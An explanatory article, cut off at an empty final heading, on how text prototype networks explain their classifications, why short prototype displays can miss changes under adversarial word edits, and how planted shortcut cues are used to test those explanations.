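# Testing whether text prototype networks reveal shortcuts and stay consistent under adversarial edits

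## How a text prototype network classifies and explains a text

A text prototype network classifies a text by its similarity to a small set of learned examples, called prototypes. For example, it labels a restaurant review positive if the review is close to prototypes that praise the food, and negative if it is close to prototypes that complain. To explain the label, the network shows the user the few prototypes that mattered most for it, usually as real texts from the training data.

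The usual alternative to a prototype network is a classifier with many layers of arithmetic that nobody can follow, plus a separate program that estimates afterwards which words most influenced the label. A prototype network needs no such program, because it computes the label from the same similarities it shows in the explanation. This advantage is limited because the similarities are between vectors, and a user who sees two similar reviews side by side still has to guess which of their common features made the vectors similar.

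### One review, step by step

In *Interactively Providing Explanations for Transformer Language Models*, Friedrich, Schramowski and colleagues (2021) took the idea from image recognition and built Proto-Trex, which puts a layer of prototypes on top of pretrained transformers, the neural networks behind today's language models. One of their examples is the restaurant review "I really like the good food and kind service here." The network that classifies it has ten prototypes, five for each class.

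The review $x$ first goes through an encoder $f$, here Sentence-BERT, a language model that produces one vector for a whole sentence. The output is the embedding,

$$e = f(x),$$

a long list of numbers that marks a point in a space with many dimensions. Texts that the encoder treats alike land near each other. The prototypes $p_1, \dots, p_m$ are points in the same space, so the network can measure how near the review lies to each of them. Proto-Trex offers two measures:

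$$s_j = -\lVert e - p_j \rVert_2 \qquad \text{or} \qquad s_j = \frac{e \cdot p_j}{\lVert e \rVert_2 \, \lVert p_j \rVert_2}.$$

The left formula is straight-line distance with a minus sign, so closer vectors score higher. The right formula is cosine similarity, which compares only the directions of the two vectors and equals 1 when they point the same way. Friedrich and colleagues got slightly higher accuracy with cosine similarity on Yelp reviews (93.59 percent against 93.13). Sourati, Deshpande and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Text Classification*, found earlier work divided over which to use and tried both.

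The ten similarities form the similarity vector, $s = (s_1, \dots, s_m)$. The network computes the label from this vector alone, so a feature of the review can affect the label only if it changes at least one of the ten similarities.

A linear layer then turns the similarity vector into one score per class. Each prototype $j$ has a weight $w_{cj}$ for each class $c$, and the score is the weighted sum

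$$z_c = \sum_{j=1}^{m} w_{cj}\, s_j .$$

Proto-Trex adds no constant term, so the whole score comes from the prototypes. A softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

$$P(c \mid x) = \frac{\exp(z_c)}{\sum_{c'} \exp(z_{c'})}.$$

With two classes, the probabilities depend only on the gap between the scores. Equal scores give each class 50 percent, and a gap of 2 gives the higher-scoring class 88 percent.

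### Nearness and contribution

Each term $w_{cj}s_j$ in the sum is the contribution of one prototype to one class. Proto-Trex ranks its prototypes by contribution and shows the top few, which make up the displayed explanation. For the review about good food and kind service, Friedrich and colleagues list these four:

| Prototype | Part of its text | Similarity | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
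| P8 | "Great hidden gem in the middle of Mandalay!" | 0.52 | 8.07 | 4.20 |
| P4 | "Service was great and food was awesome." | 0.84 | 3.04 | 2.55 |
| P6 | "I found this place very inviting and welcoming." | 0.90 | 1.21 | 1.10 |
| P2 | "This place is really high quality" | 0.79 | 1.16 | 0.92 |

P8, the prototype at the top, is the least similar of the four to the review. It praises a hidden gem, friends and good times, but mentions neither food nor service. P6 is the most similar, and its full text praises both food and service, but it contributes about a quarter as much as P8. Ranking the prototypes by similarity would put P6 first and give the user a more flattering explanation of why the review was classified as positive.

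The weights are the same for every input. Because cosine similarity cannot exceed 1, P4 can never contribute more than its weight of 3.04, even to a review identical to it. P8 contributes more than that once its similarity reaches 0.38, so it will outrank the other three for any review that resembles it even moderately. The weights also depend on the last round of training. Friedrich and colleagues trimmed the longer prototypes by a fixed rule, cutting everything after two sentences or 15 tokens (words or pieces of words), and retrained the final layer. P4's similarity to the same review was still 0.84, but its weight had risen to 5.02. P4 now ranked first in the display, and P8 had dropped out of the top four.

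A tester has to say whether the user sees prototypes ranked by their nearness to the text or by their contribution to the class score. Nearness describes where the text lies among the prototypes, but contribution is the better guide to what drove a prediction because it describes how the class score came about.

There is some evidence that the top-ranked prototype affects the classification. When Friedrich and colleagues removed it for each test text in a set of film reviews, accuracy fell from 80.05 to 69.66 percent in the Sentence-BERT network, and from 84.57 to 49.91 percent, about chance level, in a version built on the language model GPT-2. The experiment shows that the final layer depends on the displayed prototype, but not which words made the review so similar to that prototype. A shortcut would enter through those words.

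### How training places the prototypes

The prototypes start at random positions. Training then moves them, and adjusts the weights and usually part of the encoder, so as to lower a total loss. Sourati and colleagues build it from four terms:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{acc}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{clust}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{close}} - \lambda_3 L_{\text{sep}} ,$$

where the $\lambda$ factors set how much each term counts. With $N$ training texts, embeddings $e_i$ and a distance $d$, the terms work as follows.

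- The accuracy term $L_{\text{acc}}$ is the cross-entropy, which falls as the network gives the correct class a higher probability.
- The clustering term, $L_{\text{clust}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \min_j d(p_j, e_i)$, pulls every training text towards at least one prototype.
- The closeness term, $L_{\text{close}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_j \min_i d(p_j, e_i)$, pulls every prototype towards at least one training text, so that there is a text to show for it.
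- The separation term $L_{\text{sep}}$ is the average distance between prototypes, and the minus sign in front of it makes training spread them out, which reduces duplicates.

Proto-Trex uses "separation" differently, for a loss term that pushes prototypes away from training texts of other classes. A further "diversity" term keeps the prototypes apart from one another. Proto-Trex also penalises large weights to keep the network from relying too much on a single prototype. Judging by P8, the network could still rely heavily on one prototype despite this penalty.

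None of these terms depends on why texts lie close together, so a cluster of reviews that share an angry tone and a cluster that share one misleading word can lower the loss equally well. Closeness also depends on the encoder's pretraining. Sourati and colleagues froze every encoder layer except the last because training did not converge otherwise, so pretraining on general text had already determined much of what counts as close.

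### Turning a prototype back into a text

After training, a prototype is a vector, and no procedure reads a sentence straight off it. Proto-Trex solves this by projection. For each prototype the program finds the training text with the nearest embedding and moves the prototype onto that point:

$$p_j \leftarrow e_{i^*}, \qquad i^* = \arg\max_i \; \mathrm{sim}(e_i, p_j).$$

It then retrains the final layer to fit the prototypes' new positions. After that, the text shown for each prototype exactly matches the vector used in the calculation. *Proto-lm* (2023) describes a similar step that searches only training texts of the prototype's own class.

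Matching each prototype exactly to a real text lowers accuracy, because the nearest real text is seldom the best position for a prototype. With Sentence-BERT, accuracy fell slightly on Yelp reviews, from 94.13 to 93.59 percent, and by about ten points on a dataset of toxic comments, from 83.11 to 73.19 percent.

Proto-Trex also has a word-level version, whose prototypes stand for short groups of words, four in the published examples. A transformer computes each word's vector from the whole sentence, so "great" has a different vector in every review. Projecting the prototypes onto these context-dependent vectors hurt performance too much, so Friedrich and colleagues left the prototypes where training had put them and looked up the nearest neighbour only for display. The highlighted words therefore only approximate the prototype, and their vectors also carry information from the rest of the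 sentence that the display has no good way to show.

### Whole texts and spans

A network with whole-text prototypes compares each prototype with a single embedding of the entire review. This works for ten words of praise, but less well for a film review that admires the images and finds the plot predictable. One embedding has to represent both opinions, so the user cannot tell which of them produced the match.

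*ProtoLens* (Wei and Zhu, 2025) selects a passage of the input for each prototype. It splits the input into short runs of words, encodes each run and computes its cosine similarity to the prototype, which gives a profile of similarity along the text. It then fits a set of bell curves to the profile and extracts the span within one standard deviation of the centre of the curve with the largest weight. The encoder turns that span into an embedding, whose similarity to the prototype goes into the similarity vector, so a review has one embedding per prototype. The last step is a logistic regression, which for positive and negative reviews gives each prototype a single signed weight.

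In one of the paper's examples, a positive film review, the prototype for good acting has a similarity of 0.730 and a weight of 0.931. The prototype for an entertaining film has a similarity of 0.708 and a weight of 0.985. Multiplying similarity by weight gives contributions of 0.680 and 0.697, so the most similar prototype again contributes less than the other, though only slightly less here. On the IMDB film reviews, ProtoLens reached 90.3 percent accuracy, compared with 84.6 percent for MPNet without prototypes.

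At intervals during training, Wei and Zhu move each ProtoLens prototype towards the average of its three nearest candidate sentences instead of projecting it. Each prototype therefore represents a small neighbourhood, and the sentences displayed for it are samples from that neighbourhood.

Spans can help a reader find a shortcut, because the display marks the part of the input that was compared with the prototype. If a suspicious word keeps appearing in the marked spans, the reader may notice it. The reader still can't tell which words within a span produced the match, because the encoder compresses five or ten words into one vector.

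### The design in 2026

Researchers are still building prototype classifiers for text. *ProtoSiTex* (2025) extends the sub-sentence approach to hotel reviews that carry several labels. *MD-ProTector* (2026) distinguishes human writing from machine writing by keeping a separate bank of prototypes for each.

Some models that generate text also use prototypes. In *Prototype Language Models*, Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 1.6 billion parameters in which a few active prototypes contribute to the choice of each next word, along with a residual that belongs to no prototype. They decided against projection because a context in running text allows many continuations, and no single training example represents them all. In the *Prototype Transformer* of Yordanov, Forasassi and colleagues (2026), prototypes replace the attention mechanism in every layer and route information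 between positions in the text. These prototypes are parameter vectors that tend to represent concepts such as "woman", and the user never sees a training text as the reason for a decision. A language model names each prototype after inspecting the passages where that prototype is most active, and Yordanov and colleagues advise treating the names as approximations. Results on classifiers that display training texts may not hold for either kind of model.

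### What a test looks for

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in the task the classifier should learn. Suppose a restaurant chain trains a network on last year's reviews, when its airport branch was doing badly. Most reviews containing the word "airport" are complaints, so the network can score well by treating the word as a sign of a complaint. If it does, it will still classify happy customers' reviews as negative after the branch improves. In real data, nobody knows for certain which shortcuts a network has learned, so testers often insert one themselves, called a planted cue, to know in advance which shortcut to look for.

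An adversarial edit is a small change of words or characters that should preserve the meaning of a text, chosen because it changes the model's output. Spammers who write "fr33 m0ney" to get past a filter are making adversarial edits. In an example from Sourati and colleagues, a gentle breeze becomes a gentle wind, and "leaves" gains a stray capital letter. An attacker tries many variants and keeps one that works, so the edit is a much harder test than a random typo. When Sourati and colleagues began their study, others had tested prototype networks against such attacks only on images.

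The decision basis is the set of input features that the prediction depends on. A tester finds it by changing features and observing whether the prediction changes. For example, if deleting "airport" from a review changes the label from negative to positive, the word belongs to the decision basis. This method does not use the prototypes, so the tester can use its result to check them.

With the decision basis in hand, a test of the displayed explanation can come out in three ways that matter to a user.

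The explanation may reveal the shortcut. For example, if the network classifies a happy review of the airport branch as negative and displays complaints about the same branch, an attentive reader can spot the word they share.

If someone replaces one word in a positive review with a synonym and the predicted label flips to negative, the explanation may change too, showing complaints instead of praise. The user can then see that the network has matched the review to the wrong prototypes. This is useful, but the arithmetic nearly guarantees it, because each class score is a sum of contributions and can't change unless they do. The new list of complaints also doesn't identify the synonym as the cause.

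The explanation may also stay the same while the basis for the decision changes. For example, a review might complain about cold food at the airport. One network labels it negative because of the cold food, while another, trained on the chain's lopsided data, does so because of the word "airport". If both display the same three complaints about cold food, a user cannot tell which network is faulty.

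## When the displayed prototypes can stay the same while the decision changes

The label depends only on the similarity vector, so two texts with the same vector always get the same label. But users see only a short list of prototypes, often without similarity scores, and the similarities that aren't shown can change unnoticed. If an edit flips the label while the list stays the same, the list omits something the decision depended on.

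### What a short list leaves out

With two classes, positive and negative, the gap between the scores is

$$g = z_+ - z_- = \sum_{j=1}^{m} v_j s_j, \qquad v_j = w_{+j} - w_{-j}.$$

The label is positive when $g$ is above zero. Each prototype has one net weight $v_j$, which is above zero if the prototype counts towards the positive class and below zero if it counts towards the negative class. With $D$ for the set of displayed prototypes, the gap splits into two sums:

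$$g = \sum_{j \in D} v_j s_j + \sum_{j \notin D} v_j s_j .$$

A list of prototype names doesn't determine either sum, because the similarities can change while the names stay the same. If the display also gives the similarities and weights, the user can calculate the left-hand sum but not the right-hand one.

*ProtoTEx* (2022), a text prototype network, ranks prototypes by their nearness to the text and predicts with a linear layer. *ProtoTEx* calls the resulting explanations "faithful by design" because the prototypes feed directly into the prediction. This is true of the full similarity vector, but not necessarily of the few nearest prototypes, because ranking by nearness ignores the linear layer's weights.

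The longer the text, the more terms of the score the display leaves out. The model in *Learning to Explain* (2025) compares every sentence with every prototype and adds up the sentence scores. With 12 sentences and 20 prototypes, the score would have 240 terms, and a display of four sentence-prototype pairs would omit 236 of them.

### An edit that flips the label

Suppose a network measures similarity as 1 minus Euclidean distance and has four prototypes. P1 and P2 are favourable reviews, and P3 and P4 are complaints. Someone replaces a word in a positive review, and the similarities change as follows.

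| Prototype | Net weight | Similarity before | Similarity after | Contribution before | Contribution after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| P2 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| P3 | −2 | 0.10 | 0.30 | −0.20 | −0.60 |
| P4 | −3 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.00 | −0.75 |
| Sum | | | | 1.20 | −0.10 |

The gap falls from 1.20 to −0.10, so the label flips from positive to negative. The probability of the positive class drops from 77 to 48 percent. A display of the two nearest prototypes lists P1 and P2 in the same order both times.

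P1 and P2 account for only 0.15 of the total drop of 1.30. The other 1.15 comes from the two complaints, which are now closer to the review than before but still not as close as the praise. The user now sees a negative label next to two favourable reviews and may suspect that something is wrong, but can't tell from the display where to look.

### What other rankings would have shown

Ranking by absolute contribution would have shown P1 and P2 before the edit and P1 and P4 after it. This is better because it shows P4, which did more than any other prototype to flip the label. But the list is still incomplete. P1 and P4 together contribute 0.15, which would make the review positive, so P3 is also needed to explain the negative label.

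A display can also rank prototypes by their contribution to the predicted class. If P1 and P2 have weights only for the positive class, and P3 and P4 only for the negative class, the display would show P1 and P2 before the edit, and P4 and P3 after it. The top-2 overlap for this one edit is 100 percent when ranking by nearness, 50 percent by absolute contribution and 0 percent by contribution to the predicted class.

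Something similar happens in trained networks, at least on images. *A Robust Prototype-Based Network with Interpretable RBF Classifier Foundations* (Saralajew, Rana and colleagues, 2024) describes a photograph of a crow that the network PIP-Net classified as a raven. The prototype most similar to the photograph was a feather pattern that correctly pointed to a crow. A hooked-beak prototype was less similar but had a larger weight, and it decided the label.

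Saralajew and colleagues replaced PIP-Net's final layer with one whose weights are probabilities, so that a large weight cannot inflate a small similarity. Accuracy on bird photographs rose from 84.3 to 87.8 percent. It fell to 28.6 percent when they allowed only evidence from features that were present, so the higher accuracy depended on also counting the absence of features as evidence. A list of nearest prototypes does not show which absent features supported the label.

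A simpler option is to print each displayed prototype's similarity and weight side by side, so that a reader can work out its contribution. The ProtoLens paper *Advancing Interpretability in Text Classification through Prototype Learning* (2024) does this in its examples.

Designers can also change the decision rule. In the text model of *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), each class is scored by the similarity of its nearest prototype, so the nearest prototype overall determines the label. Under this rule, the edited review would have stayed positive, because P1, at 0.45, still scores higher than P3, at 0.30. The label can't change while the nearest prototype stays the same, which rules out the failure described above. However, the model ignores all other prototypes, even if several complaints are almost as close as the nearest piece of praise.

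### How far the embedding has to move

The weights also limit how much the score can change for a given movement of the embedding. Let $e$ be the embedding of the original text, $e'$ that of the edited text, and $\delta = \lVert e' - e \rVert_2$ the distance between them. By the triangle inequality, the direct way from $e'$ to a prototype is never longer than the detour through $e$:

$$\lVert e' - p_j \rVert_2 \le \delta + \lVert e - p_j \rVert_2 .$$

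The same holds with $e$ and $e'$ swapped, so the distance to any prototype changes by at most $\delta$. So does the similarity, which is 1 minus that distance. Adding up over all prototypes gives

$$|g' - g| \;\le\; \sum_j |v_j|\,|s'_j - s_j| \;\le\; \delta \sum_j |v_j| .$$

The absolute weights in the example add up to 8. The gap was 1.2, so an edit must shift the embedding by at least 1.2/8 = 0.15 to flip the label. The edit in the table shifted it by at least 0.25, because the distance to P4 fell from 1.00 to 0.75.

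The bound is conservative because the score falls by the full $8\delta$ only if the embedding moves directly away from P1 and P2 and directly towards P3 and P4, which requires all four prototypes to lie on one line with it. A shift below 0.15 therefore cannot flip the decision, while a larger one may or may not. The same bound holds for cosine similarity if all embeddings and prototypes are scaled to length 1.

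Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers*, prove a similar result for classifiers that take the label of the nearest prototype. The decision can flip only after a shift of at least half the difference between the distance to the nearest wrong prototype and the distance to the nearest right one, because a single shift can shorten the first distance and lengthen the second. In the original review, these distances are 0.90 and 0.50, so the minimum shift is 0.20.

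Such guarantees can fall well short of what a network withstands in practice. Saralajew and colleagues trained a prototype classifier without an encoder to recognize handwritten digits and be robust against small changes. It classified 62.8 percent of the digits correctly under attack, but their bound could guarantee only 15.2 percent. They attribute part of the bound's weakness to repeated use of the triangle inequality.

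### From embeddings to words

The bound applies to movements of the embedding, but people edit words. The final layer does not control how far a one-word change moves the embedding, which could be 0.01 or 2. *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models* (Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash, 2019) makes the same point about image networks, where fixed weights in the last layer do not help if the encoder's output is unstable.

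To say anything about words, a tester needs a limit on the encoder as well, of the form

$$\lVert f(x') - f(x) \rVert_2 \le K \, d(x, x'),$$

where $d$ measures how far apart two texts are. A function with such a limit is called Lipschitz, and $K$ is its Lipschitz constant. If one changed character could shift the embedding by at most 0.05, flipping the label in the example would take at least three changed characters.

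Finding a suitable $d$ is the hard part. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) explains that the usual definition assumes numerical inputs, so work on text uses the Levenshtein distance, the minimum number of characters to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. This distance ignores meaning. Turning "breeze" into "wind" takes six changes, while inserting "not" and a space takes four and can reverse a review's meaning.

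In *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) trained ordinary convolutional text classifiers with such a limit built in. These are much simpler than the transformers in current text prototype networks. On AG-News, a set of news articles on four topics, they could guarantee a correct label for 38.80 percent of the articles under any change of one character, and for 13.93 percent under any change of two. A classifier that gave every article the same topic would be right for about 25 percent under any edit. Replacing a single word usually changes more than two characters, so these guarantees usually don't cover synonym attacks.

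A tester can still use the bound to check individual edits. The tester runs both versions of a text through the encoder to measure the shift, and if it is below the bound, the label cannot have flipped. How often real edits change the displayed prototypes has to be measured, and a later section covers this.

### Explanations that guarantee the label

In *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022) propose a measure that applies to the problem in the worked example. They define the "consistency" of an explanation as the probability that another text with the same explanation gets the same label. Suppose 100 test reviews all display P1 and P2, and the network labels 90 positive and 10 negative. Consistency is 0.9 for each positive review and 0.1 for each negative one, or 0.82 on average.

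The result depends on the texts in the sample. Decision changes that leave the display unchanged may be rare among ordinary reviews but easy to find by editing words until one occurs. The measure also requires that multiple reviews share the same explanation. If the display includes similarities to four decimal places, hardly any two reviews do, so there is almost nothing to compare.

*Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) seeks explanations that guarantee the label for every input they fit. The paper works with images and starts with an invented example that has two species of penguin and five prototypes. The prototype of a royal penguin's beak has a similarity of 8 to the input, and the other four have similarities of 1, 3, 1 and 2. The scores are 115 for royal penguin and 47 for emperor penguin. If the similarities to the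 two emperor prototypes rise from 1 and 3 to 6 and 7, the emperor score becomes 137 and the label changes to emperor penguin. The royal beak is still the most similar prototype, so showing only the top prototype gives the same explanation for both labels.

Their remedy is to keep adding prototypes, starting with the most similar, until no other label is possible. Every prototype outside the list is known to be less similar than the last one on it, which limits how much it can contribute. In the review example, P1 and P2 are not enough for the original text. P3 and P4 could each have a similarity of up to 0.40, and the gap could then be as low as

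$$1.00 + 0.40 - 2(0.40) - 3(0.40) = -0.60 .$$

With P3 on the list at 0.10, P4 can't exceed 0.10, so the gap is at least 0.90 and the positive label is certain. For the edited text, the list must include all four prototypes, because the negative label depends on P4, which ranks last. The guarantee also requires exact similarities and weights, so three names alone would not be enough.

Soria and colleagues can use the known distances between prototypes to tighten these limits. If P1 and P4 are 1.2 apart, a text 0.50 from P1 must be at least 0.70 from P4, so the upper limit on its similarity to P4 falls from 0.40 to 0.30.

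They applied the method to ProtoPNet, the image network that many later prototype networks build on. Training started with ten prototypes per class, and the usual display shows about ten prototypes. The table gives the average number of prototypes needed to guarantee the label when they are listed in order of similarity.

| Images | Prototypes at start | Needed, all images | Needed, correct label | Needed, wrong label |
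|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 100 | 8.8 | 8.8 | none sampled |
| Cars (Stanford Cars) | 1,960 | 24.9 | 12.3 | 140.6 |
| Objects, 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 100 | 41.4 | 36.9 | 61.9 |
| Cats and dogs (Oxford Pet) | 370 | 77.7 | 67.9 | 122.8 |
| Birds (CUB-200) | 2,000 | 239.3 | 217.0 | 352.0 |
| Flowers (Oxford Flowers) | 1,020 | 287.7 | 193.6 | 525.5 |
| Objects, 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 1,000 | 896.6 | 867.6 | 940.8 |

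On average, ten prototypes are enough only for the digits. Soria and colleagues conclude that nearly all of ProtoPNet's original explanations are misleading. This is somewhat too strong, because the method considers every combination of similarities within the limits, including combinations that no photograph would produce. It shows that the usual explanation does not guarantee the label, but not that a real image with the same explanation gets a different label.

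These numbers are a poor guide to how long the list would be for text. A network for restaurant reviews may have two classes and ten prototypes, and it could display all ten. The reasoning still applies to text because it concerns only the steps after the encoder. The CIFAR-10 experiment is the closest match to a network with whole-text prototypes, because its encoder produced one vector per image. In that experiment, using the distances between prototypes cut the average explanation from 41.4 prototypes to 8.7.

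The original method does not work with cosine similarity, which many text networks use. *Beyond $L_2$* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, 2026) extended it by measuring angles, which, unlike cosine similarity, obey the triangle inequality. On the bird photographs, ranked lists from a network with cosine similarity needed 58 prototypes on average, compared with 314 for a newly trained ProtoPNet and 18 for PIP-Net, which gives most prototypes a weight of zero for most classes. The number varied widely between images, with standard deviations of 156, 218 and 38, respectively. A text network with few non-zero weights should also need shorter lists, but none of these experiments used text.

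### A path around the prototypes

In the networks described so far, the complete list of similarities and weights determines the label. This is not true of the Prototype Language Models of Ley and colleagues, which generate text one token at a time. Their network represents the context as a vector $h$, selects the prototypes most similar to it, and rebuilds as much of $h$ as it can from them. The remainder is the residual $r$. Both parts feed the scores of the possible next tokens:

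$$\ell = W r + \sum_{i \in \mathcal{K}} a_i \, W p_i ,$$

where $\mathcal{K}$ is the set of active prototypes, $a_i$ is the similarity of prototype $i$, and the matrix $W$ turns a vector into one score per token. Suppose that the prototypes favour "good" over "bad" by 0.5 in two different contexts. If the residual favours "bad" by 0.2 in one context and by 0.7 in the other, the model prefers "good" in the first and "bad" in the second, with the same prototypes active to the same degree.

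The largest of these models has 1,600-dimensional vectors and at most 32 active prototypes, so at least 1,568 dimensions are orthogonal to all the active prototypes. The residual can rotate within those dimensions without changing any active similarity, as long as no other prototype enters the top 32.

Ley and colleagues measured how much the residual matters in a small model trained on children's stories. With 16 active prototypes, removing the residual raised the prediction error (cross-entropy) from 1.25 to 1.89, and removing the prototypes raised it to 9.33. The prediction therefore depends mostly on the prototypes, but the residual is too large to ignore. Removing the residual raised the error by 0.20 with 64 active prototypes and by 0.95 with eight, so a shorter list of prototypes is easier to read but leaves out more of what the prediction depends on.

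A display can include the residual because the model makes it available as a separate term. One of the paper's figures breaks a prediction down into four named prototypes and an "Other" column, which combines the residual with the remaining 12 active prototypes. Showing the residual separately from those prototypes would be better for a test, because a change in "Other" could come from a prototype that the user can look up or from the residual, which has no training text to show.

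### When even the full similarity vector stays the same

The cases so far all involve a changed prediction. The basis for a decision can also change while the prediction and the entire similarity vector stay the same, in which case no ranking rule or longer list of prototypes will reveal the change.

Suppose an encoder places every review containing "cold" or "airport" at one point near the complaints, and every other review near the praise. "The soup was cold" and "The soup at the airport was hot" then have the same embedding, so the network computes the same similarities and displays the same complaints about cold food for both. Changing "cold" to "hot" in the first review changes the network's prediction to positive, as does changing "airport" to "harbour" in the second. The two original reviews get identical explanations, even though the network labels the first correctly for a good reason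 and the second wrongly because of a shortcut.

The similarity vector describes where the encoder has placed one text. To find which words the decision depends on, a tester needs to know where the encoder would place slightly different texts, and the original text's similarities don't show this. The tester can change words and rerun the network, but may need to change more than one word at a time. For example, "The soup at the airport was cold" stays negative when either "airport" or "cold" changes alone, so a tester who tries only single changes would wrongly conclude that neither word matters.

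Real encoders are less extreme than this one, but training makes them more like it. The clustering term in the training loss pulls each text towards its nearest prototype, whichever features placed it there. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) describes a related effect, called neural collapse, that can occur in ordinary classifiers. When training continues long after the classifier has stopped making errors, the last-layer embeddings of each class shrink towards the class average. The final layer would then receive almost the same embedding for a complaint about cold food as for a complaint that merely mentions the airport.

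It is unclear how common this collapse is in text classifiers. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) looked for it in BERT-Base, an ordinary transformer classifier, on online comments and sentence pairs, and found no strong evidence of it within the usual number of training steps. Prototype networks could be more or less prone to collapse than BERT-Base. Their clustering term, which BERT-Base lacked, pulls embeddings toward prototypes, but freezing most of the encoder, as Sourati and colleagues did, limits how far the embeddings can move.

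Two reviews can have the same or nearly the same similarities without having identical embeddings. If their embeddings are 0.01 apart, the bound above limits the difference to 0.08 in the score gap of the four-prototype network and to 0.01 in any similarity. Even distant embeddings can have the same similarity vector. Ten prototypes provide only ten distances, while an embedding often has 768 dimensions, so many different points lie at the same ten distances. Even if the encoder keeps "cold" and "airport" well apart, comparing them with the prototypes can therefore produce the same similarities.

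## Planting a shortcut and confirming that the classifier uses it

Two reviews can have the same similarities to the prototypes for different reasons, so a tester can't judge a prototype display without already knowing what the network based its decision on. The tester therefore plants a cue, trains the network, and confirms that its predictions follow the cue before looking at the prototypes.

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) developed this procedure in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* for salience methods, which are meant to highlight the words that mattered most for a prediction. They used two classifiers without prototypes, BERT and an LSTM (an older type of network that reads a text one word at a time), so their figures show what to expect from such classifiers. Only the last step depends on the type of explanation, so the procedure also works for prototype networks with a few additions.

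### Building the training data

1. Choose a cue and the label that goes with it.
2. Draw texts at random from the original training data, insert the cue at random positions, and give each text the label that the cue dictates, whatever the text says.
3. Add these texts to the original data. In the same way, build a test set in which every text contains the cue.
4. Train one network on the mixed data and another of the same design on the original data alone.
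5. Check that the first network uses the cue and that the second can't predict the cue's labels.
6. Compare the displayed explanations with the cue.

Bastings and colleagues made the mixed data 20 percent larger than the original. A tester with 10,000 restaurant reviews would add 2,000 with the cue, so one review in six would contain it. They chose this share without tuning it, aiming for enough examples that the classifier would learn the cue but few enough not to hurt its performance on ordinary text.

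The cues are made-up tokens, such as "#0" and "#1", that don't occur in the original data. The table shows each of the three types with a review that complains about cold soup but gets a positive label because of the cue.

| Cue type | Rule | Example with a positive label |
|---|---|---|
| Single token | "#0" means negative, "#1" means positive | "The soup #1 was cold." |
| Token in context | The same, but only if "contoken" is also in the text | "The contoken soup was #1 cold." |
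| Ordered pair | Both tokens occur, and the first one decides | "The #1 soup was #0 cold." |

The two-token types imitate real shortcuts, which often depend on several words in the right order, like the rating "3 out of 10" in a film review. For these types, Bastings and colleagues also inserted one of the tokens into some of the original texts without changing the label. A network that treats any inserted token as the shortcut gets those texts wrong, so it has to learn the whole rule.

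Ordered pairs of tokens may be too hard for some prototype networks to learn. Bastings and colleagues allowed up to 50 tokens between the two tokens in a pair. ProtoLens compares each prototype with a short span of the input, which would often contain only one of the two and so lose their order. A network that embeds the whole text represents both tokens in a single embedding, so it should learn the order more easily.

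A made-up token also needs a vector. The classifiers of Bastings and colleagues could adjust every token's vector during training, including those of the new tokens. In a network whose encoder is mostly frozen, like those of Sourati and colleagues, "#1" may keep its initial random vector, and the last layer then has to learn to respond to it. The tester can unfreeze the new tokens' vectors or use a rare real word that already has a trained vector. The protocol allows real words as long as the data contain no counterexamples. To use "airport" as a sign of a complaint, for example, the tester would first have to remove every positive review that mentions an airport.

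### Checking that the network uses the cue

The network trained on the mixed data should classify nearly every text correctly on the test set where every text has the cue. Bastings and colleagues ran this check on nine combinations of three datasets and three cue types. BERT's accuracy averaged 99.91 percent and never fell below 99.7 percent. The LSTM's lowest accuracy was 99.8 percent.

The network trained on the original data should do no better than chance on the same texts, and all such networks in the paper scored 50 percent. This shows that nothing else in the texts gives the label away.

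Planting the shortcut should hardly change accuracy on text without the cue. BERT lost 0.6 percentage points on SST-2, a set of short sentences from film reviews, and 0.2 points each on the longer IMDB reviews and on Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. A larger loss would mean that planting the shortcut had also changed how the network handles text without the cue, so the tester would no longer be studying the intended classifier.

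The accuracy on the all-cue test set also gives a rough estimate of how often the cue decides. Let $q$ be the share of texts in which it does. The cue's label is random with respect to what the text says, so the network gets about half of the remaining texts right by luck. With two classes, the accuracy is

$$A = q + \frac{1-q}{2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad q = 2A - 1 .$$

The cue determines the classifier's prediction for about 99.4 percent of the texts when accuracy is 99.7 percent, but for only half of them when accuracy is 75 percent, even though 75 percent may look like a decent result.

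Testers therefore need to check that the network uses the cue. Omitting a cue that the network doesn't use is not a failure of the explanation. With 75 percent accuracy, a perfectly faithful display would omit the cue for half the texts, and a tester who skipped the check would wrongly count every one of those omissions as a failure.

Networks sometimes ignore a planted cue. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) trained sound classifiers on recordings in which a sound usually came with an irrelevant second one. It reports that accuracy fell without the second sound for four of the pairs, including birds with wind. It found no evidence of a shortcut for dogs with clocks, so an explanation that doesn't mention the clock would be correct in that case.

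Accuracy on ordinary text doesn't show whether a classifier uses a planted shortcut. In *DISCO*, Zhang, Setty and colleagues (2024) planted phrases such as "this review is crawled" in 20 or 80 percent of the texts used to train ordinary classifiers. Of the texts containing a phrase, 60 or 90 percent had the label paired with it. Accuracy on clean test texts hardly changed in any setting. Their method for finding shortcuts recovered the phrases when both percentages were high, except on SST-2. A missing phrase could mean that the method failed or that the classifier never learned the phrase. Accuracy on a test set where every text contains the phrase helps to distinguish the two.

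Averages don't show whether the cue determined the label of a particular text, so it is worth deleting the cue from each text used in the later tests and running the network again. "The soup #1 was cold" should change from positive to negative when "#1" is removed. A review that praises the soup stays positive after the same deletion, even if the cue contributed to its label. The most useful test texts are therefore those in which the cue contradicts the content, which make up about half of a randomly built set.

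### Additional checks for prototype networks

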